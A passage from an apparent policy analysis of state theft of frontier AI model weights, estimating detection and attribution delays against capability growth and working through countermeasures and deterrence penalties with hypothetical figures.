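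AI models improve a great deal in that time. METR, an organisation that evaluates them, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks they can complete, mostly software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 2.2 times in eight months, so the best models at the time of the accusation would handle tasks nearly five times as long as the stolen model could.

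| Scenario | Days to detection | Days from detection to official attribution | Total days | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 9 | 28 | 37 | 0.3 | 1.3 times |
| Central | 122 | 122 | 244 | 2.2 | 4.7 times |
| Central, with the lag of famous cases | 122 | 240 | 362 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Slow | 393 | 525 | 918 | 8.4 | About 330 times |

The fast case combines the median detection time for victims who discover an intrusion themselves with the time to the first formal statement on SolarWinds. The slow case combines the BRICKSTORM average with the delay after the attack on the UK Electoral Commission. Its last figure assumes that the trend continues for two and a half years, which is uncertain. All four rows assume that the thief copied a newly finished model on the first day, and they exclude undetected thefts.

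These doublings limit how long the stolen weights give the thief a head start. If the thief's own developers were eight months behind at the time of the theft, in the central case they might reach the same level without the weights by the time of the accusation. The thief would by then have used up its head start, or used it to build something better. But the stolen model would be as capable as ever. If it could find flaws in a power company's software on the day of the theft, it could still find them eight months later, unless someone had repaired them.

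### Punishing a thief and hindering its use of the model

A government can punish a thief years later by charging officers once it has the evidence, as the United States did 983 days after the attack on the Winter Olympics. Measures that make the stolen model less useful have to come much sooner, but some of them don't require knowing which state was responsible.

| Measure | What officials need to know | When it is useful |
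|---|---|---|
| Seize the server holding the copy | Which machine it is | Before the thief copies the weights again, perhaps within hours |
| Repair software that the model could attack | Which model the thief took | Before the thief uses it, and to some extent afterwards |
| Restrict the thief's supply of chips or rented computing power | Which state or company has the model | While the model still gives an advantage |
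| Impose sanctions or bring charges | Who was responsible, with evidence fit to publish or show a court | Even years later |

Seizing a server would work only if there were no copies of the weights elsewhere, and the thief may have several. The thieves who robbed Bybit had to move the stolen money through exchanges that could block them, but a state can run a stolen model on its own computers without anyone's permission.

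Fixing vulnerable software early looks more promising. Before Anthropic released a model of Mythos's class to the public, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure important software. A developer that discovered a theft could quickly do something similar. It would need to detect the theft soon after it happened, but could wait to find out who was responsible.

To restrict a thief's supply of chips, a government must know who the thief is, but it doesn't have to name the thief publicly. It can tighten export controls or warn cloud companies without explaining why. If it needs allies to join in, though, it must show them evidence, and that can take months.

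### Deterrence when the prize is enormous

In the simple deterrence model, a penalty must be about 8.3 times the gain to deter ordinary espionage. If a state valued a frontier model at $5 billion, the penalty would have to be about $42 billion. The $5 billion figure is hypothetical, and a state that expected a military advantage might value the model much more highly.

The same stakes could also make punishment more likely. Lindsay argues that victims investigate hardest when they have lost something valuable, and the American government would probably put its best investigators and intelligence sources on such a case. Officials who dismissed the theft of personnel records as ordinary espionage might consider harsher penalties, such as broad trade restrictions, for the theft of a model that could help build weapons. Those penalties could come closer to the sums in this example.

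| Case | Detection | Attribution | Punishment | Combined chance | Penalty needed to protect $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary espionage | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.12 | $42 billion |
| Determined victim | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.38 | $13 billion |
| Determined victim, stealthier thief | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.15 | $33 billion |

If the victim is determined to identify the thief, the penalty needed to deter the theft falls by more than two thirds. But high stakes can make investigators work harder only after somebody has noticed the theft, and a state that wants a model badly enough to risk such penalties will also use its best hackers and its most closely guarded software flaws. If that lowers the chance of detection from 50% to 20%, most of the improvement disappears.

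The gain also depends on what the thief could get without stealing the weights. Suppose distillation would already give it $3 billion of the $5 billion. Stealing the weights then adds only $2 billion, and with the chances for ordinary espionage, a penalty of about $17 billion would be enough to deter it. If developers made distillation half as useful, theft would add $3.5 billion and the necessary penalty would rise to about $29 billion. Anthropic also argues in its August report, without giving numbers, that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder.
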